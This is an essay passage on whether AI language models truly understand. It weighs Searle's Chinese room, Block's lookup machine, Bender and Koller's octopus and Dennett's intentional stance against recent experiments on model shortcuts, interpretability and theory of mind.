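People who rely on an AI system usually assume its words mean what a colleague's would. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to define a conflict of interest, gets a textbook answer, and then has it check two hundred grant applications for conflicts. The answer would be reasonable evidence that a new employee could do the job, but poor evidence that the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested could. The manager would learn more by giving the assistant a few pairs of applications that differ only in the fact that matters, such as whether a reviewer is the applicant's business partner or just has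 the same surname.

An unintended rule can go unnoticed for a long time. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which worked because the shapes on top hid parts of the one below. If it had said only that it found the bottom shape, nobody would have had a reason to doubt it. But the same rule could pick a thin cross on top of the stack, because a thin cross also fills little of the rectangle around it.

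Beger and colleagues point out that a system searching for patterns in proteins may do better if it uses concepts that people don't. But they argue that systems that work with people need human abstractions, partly to explain themselves in terms people understand.

Whether the mistakes are consistent also matters. A person who mixes up second and third cousins will probably do it the same way every time, so her family can learn to allow for it. The Claude model that got third cousins right and then marked the answer wrong showed no consistent error that its users could learn to allow for.

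## Is behaving as if one understands the same as understanding?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that we could say a machine thinks if a human judge, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, couldn't tell which was which. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen as evidence that language models can now pass this test. Philosophers had argued long before then that a machine could pass it without understanding anything. Their examples were imaginary, but their arguments now apply to systems that millions of people use.

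### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, had a particular kind of program in mind. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written software that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer, as a person would, that he didn't. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle replied with a thought experiment:

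1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him two more batches, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes.
3. He follows the rules, which lead him to pass certain Chinese symbols back out.
4. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he passes out are answers.
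5. With practice and better rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

The man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he has everything that a computer running the program would have. Searle therefore concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine. He thought understanding depends on what brains can physically cause, and he left open whether other materials could do the same.

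According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that one of the symbols refers to hamburgers.

This answer rests on the doubtful assumption that if something in the man's head understood Chinese, he would understand it too. Someone who had never heard of chess could memorise a chess program that codes every move as a number, and carry it out without knowing that he was playing a game. His head would then contain a process that plays good chess. Searle could object that playing chess is only something a process does, and that understanding is more than that. But the thought experiment was supposed to establish this, so he can't assume it.

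*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the systems reply is incomplete too, because its supporters can't say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it.

### A machine that looks up every answer

A year after Searle's argument, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

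Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every joke it makes. He compares it to a man who may hardly know how to play chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence.

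The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation:

number of conversations = (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition.

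He is right about the definition, but the number of possible conversations matters a great deal when judging real systems. No computer could store more than a minute fraction of them, so a system that replies sensibly to whatever the judge types must work out most of its replies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes the same point about Searle's room. A Chinese speaker can add any two numbers, and no finite table lists every sum, so the room's rules must include a method of addition.

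The method could still be shallow. Block points out that a machine would only have to do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation, so a smaller table and some tricks might be enough. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

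Language models also take shortcuts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites research showing that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word and rely on superficial patterns in others. A sensible answer to a familiar question may therefore come from something like Block's lookup table. An answer to a question unlike any in the training data is much better evidence of whether a model understands, which is why Ullman's transparent-bag test was more informative than another story about Sally would have been.

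### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their argument at language models in particular. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to achieve:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them. "Open the window!", for example, is paired with wanting somebody to open a window. On their account, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn this relation, however much text it is trained on, because the text contains the expressions but not the intents.

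They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes her coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote such things, and A takes this as a sincere compliment. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus, which has never come across a stick or a bear, can't help. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, much the same question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

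Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than from the objects the word refers to. Philosophers call this idea conceptual role theory. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass, make them bigger than a house, or sell them only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people would still pay for them to have letters delivered. Since the concept of a stamp is tied to the concept of payment, nobody had to learn separately that a credit card could buy a stamp when credit cards appeared.

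Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations because the people who wrote it were thinking with them. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. In their view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts. They don't claim that the models of 2022 had fully human concepts, and they mention knowledge of people's goals and desires among the things missing.

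Others maintain that words refer to things, but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that the words language models produce may refer to things in much the same way, since the models learn from that community's texts.

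Experiments with stories like the transparent bag offer some support to both sides. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study in which many of the models' mistakes disappeared once Pi and colleagues spelled out what such changes to a story implied, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. It seems that the models lacked a connection between "transparent" and "can see what's inside", and that a sentence of text could supply it, as Piantadosi and Hill would expect. Bender and Koller could reply that people who have used a clear bag don't need to be told that they can see into it.

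Bender and Koller's argument also applies less directly to today's leading models, which learn from people's ratings, and often from images, as well as from text. They accept that a system could learn meaning from additions to text, to the extent that these carry information about what speakers intend. They predicted that a system trained on text alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The success of current models doesn't refute this prediction, because these models have learned from more than text.

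Searle considered a robot with a camera and argued that its pictures would reach the man in the Chinese room as more symbols he couldn't read. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* argues instead that the Chinese room argument would not work against a robot that could pick out the things its symbols refer to. It adds that no test of behaviour, however demanding, can guarantee that a system has a mind.

### Beliefs as a way of predicting

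The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people who make these arguments were looking for something that doesn't exist. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can rely on its design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what it would do. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate the currents in its circuits and probably hasn't read its program. But she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger.

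Dennett thought that any system, including a person, has beliefs if we can reliably predict it in this way, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

Searle found this kind of view absurd because it attributes beliefs to thermostats. The computer scientist John McCarthy had accepted that consequence, and Searle objected that if a theory implies minds are everywhere, it can't explain what makes them special. A defender of Dennett can answer that we gain nothing by attributing beliefs to a thermostat, since we can already predict what it will do from its design. But we need to attribute beliefs to people, and perhaps to language models, to predict what they will do.

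A system that does well in familiar cases and badly in odd ones is a harder case. When de Haan and colleagues gave ordinary Sally-Anne stories to reasoning models, we could have predicted nearly every answer by assuming that the models knew people act on what they have seen. But the same assumption would have misled us about Claude with reasoning turned off, which answered that Jake, a character in a less familiar story, believed his own false label.

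If a model makes such mistakes consistently, we can predict it better by attributing a different belief to it, for example that people trust labels. If it contradicts itself, like the Claude model that marked its own correct answer about third cousins as wrong, no set of beliefs will predict it well. Dennett could say that there is then no fact about what the model believes on that point. This seems a fair description of a system that understands some things and not others.

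However, the intentional stance gives us no way to know in advance where its predictions will fail. Imagine two models that have given the same answers so far, one because it tracks what each character can see and the other because it recognises the plot. Dennett can say that they differ in how they *would* answer questions not yet asked. But we would have to ask those questions or look inside the models to find out, and looking inside may be safer for a system that is about to drive a car or advise a patient. Block's machine is a deeper problem for Dennett, because its replies would be sensible whatever the judge typed. In systems that can actually exist, an internal difference will probably affect behaviour eventually.

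### Kinds and degrees of understanding

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that, in a 2022 survey, researchers who work on language models were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they concluded that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's.

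According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, Huili Chen and colleagues made a distinction in 2026 between accounts of understanding based on ability, where the test is whether a machine succeeds, and accounts based on models, where the test is whether it has suitable internal representations. A system can pass one test and fail the other. Claude Sonnet 4 solved a puzzle about the middle of a row by comparing digits, so it had the ability without the intended concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in nearly the opposite position, because it could tell that Mary didn't know about the mould in her crisps but often failed to use this to predict what she would do.

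Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all. He argued that a computer has no understanding, as he had none of Chinese, rather than a partial understanding like his German. Saying that understanding comes in degrees therefore doesn't answer him unless there is some reason to think a computer has any, and he would not accept good behaviour as a reason.

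Evidence from inside a model might provide one. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers who study knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They look for three kinds of connection in language models:

- In *conceptual* understanding, one internal pattern of activity links the many forms in which a thing can appear.
- In *state-of-the-world* understanding, the model connects such patterns into facts and keeps track of changes.
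- In *principled* understanding, a compact rule replaces a collection of memorised facts.

Their main example of the first kind comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up, whether in different languages, in an indirect description or in a picture. It was most active only for that bridge, so it didn't just stand for bridges or landmarks. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answered that it had none. After the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influenced what the model wrote rather than merely accompanying the topic.

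One proposed sign of principled understanding is an effect called grokking. During training, a network may seem for a long time only to memorise its examples. Then it abruptly begins to solve new ones, and its internal workings usually become simpler. Such a network no longer works like Block's machine, because it doesn't depend on a stored list.

We could look for the concept of a promise in the same way. The pattern should respond to "I'll be there, I swear" and to a nod that settles a deal, but not to a weather forecast or a threat. Strengthening it should make the model predict an apology from someone who doesn't turn up. Zhu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They found a direction using questions about belief, then used it to change a model's predictions about action.

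Internal evidence of understanding has to be specific to the task. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorised fragments and crude shortcuts in the same model. If we found a good representation of promises in a model, we would still have to check that the model used it to answer a particular question. Searle could also dismiss all of this evidence as more symbol manipulation. But someone who accepts the evidence and still denies any understanding needs to explain what is missing, and whatever is missing has so far made no difference to what the system can anticipate.

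### The debate in 2026

*Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) argues that many sceptics make one of two mistakes. Some infer that because predicting the next word is a simple goal, the model's internal workings must be simple too. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which are also simple goals, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. Others treat an ability as all or nothing, so they take a model's failure on Ullman's altered stories as proof that it has no theory of mind. By that standard, many people would lack abilities they obviously have to some degree.

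These objections work against two bad arguments, but they aren't evidence that models understand. Failures can also be informative without being decisive. Mistakes that follow a familiar plot suggest that the model's correct answers may have followed it too.

Some researchers still doubt that AI systems understand what they appear to understand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's proposal that language models have only "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. It also reports that van Rooij and Guest call current AI systems "decoys", because researchers may mistake success at a task for humanlike thinking.

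Masley (2026) takes the other side in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, though he doesn't claim that the models have minds like ours. He points out that nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals used to lift things. He argues that the choice of words matters because people who deny that AI can think tend to infer that it can't discover anything new or plan, and so isn't very dangerous.

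Recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics are evidence against the first of those inferences. They are weaker evidence about whether AI understands people, because proving a theorem doesn't require knowing what anyone believes or wants.

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the 2022 review with Krakauer, calls AI a form of "alien intelligence". Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that we lack adequate ways to measure how machines think. She wants researchers to adapt methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which can't explain how they reached an answer. The horse Clever Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer either, but a tester could discover this only by changing the conditions. Mitchell, Beger and colleagues likewise changed the conditions for language models by replacing the digits in a puzzle with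 unfamiliar symbols.

She and Masley disagree less than their language suggests. Both think current AI works differently from a human mind, and neither thinks this difference settles what AI can do.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with children. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026), she uses stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and often escapes its maker's control. The John Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that this isn't the right story for current systems. In the folk tale about stone soup, travellers boil a stone in water, and villagers add ingredients until it becomes a good meal. If AI is like the soup, much of the credit belongs to the people whose writing the models learned from.

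Gopnik has long argued that an intelligent machine should be able to learn about the world as a child does, as well as talk about it like an adult. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes an experiment in which Gopnik's team compared four-year-olds with AI models of the time. The task was to work out which combinations of blocks made on-screen machines light up. Models have since become far better at this sort of problem, as their progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games shows. But the models did not choose those games or set their goals, while a child at play usually decides for herself what is worth finding out.

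Children also learn from other people in a way that language models don't. Bender and Koller cite research in which babies learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person who played with them, but not from television. Toddlers learned a new word from someone paying attention to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Children seem to use some grasp of what others are attending to when they learn words, whereas a language model has to learn about other minds largely from words. This difference in how they learn doesn't tell us how much a model can eventually understand.

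### Does understanding another person require feeling?

Much of the disagreement about whether machines understand is really about whether they are conscious. Masley borrows two senses of "conscious" from Block, the inventor of the look-up machine. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience itself, such as the feeling of a toothache. A mind has *access consciousness* of a piece of information when many of its processes can use that information at once. A system might have access consciousness without experiencing anything.

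Searle's example shows that consciousness isn't enough for understanding, since the man in the room is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese. Consciousness also doesn't seem necessary for every kind of understanding. For example, readers of Winograd's sentence about the councilmen usually work out who "they" are without being aware of doing so. Masley argues that human understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it depends on access consciousness, which current models can replicate.

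Other people's feelings are the hardest case for the view that behaving as if one understands is the same as understanding. If people understand one another's feelings by simulation, they have to notice how they would feel themselves, which a system that feels nothing can't do. It could learn that widows often cry and sleep badly, but it might not foresee that one of them will keep paying for her husband's phone so that she can ring it and hear his voice. The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red has been like for everyone else.

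The opposing view is that most of what we need to know about a feeling is how it relates to other things: what causes it, what eases it and what it makes people do. Writers have described all of this at length. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text learned much of how colours relate to one another. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant words are closely matched people's. Having feelings can even make it harder to judge someone else's, as when a man who loves surprise parties throws one for a friend who dreads them.

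The two sides often mean different things by "grasp". If grasping grief means knowing what it is like, then by definition only a being that can feel grief can grasp it. That doesn't mean a system that can't feel grief would be worse at anticipating what a grieving person will do. That depends on whether it would keep making certain mistakes however much it learned.

GPT-4's weaker ratings of words for touch and movement could be mistakes of this kind, but they could also come from having no body or from too little text on the subject. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a model feels anything. People blind from birth are conscious but have never seen a colour, so comparing their judgements about colour with those of a model trained only on text could help separate the effects of lacking a sense from those of lacking consciousness.
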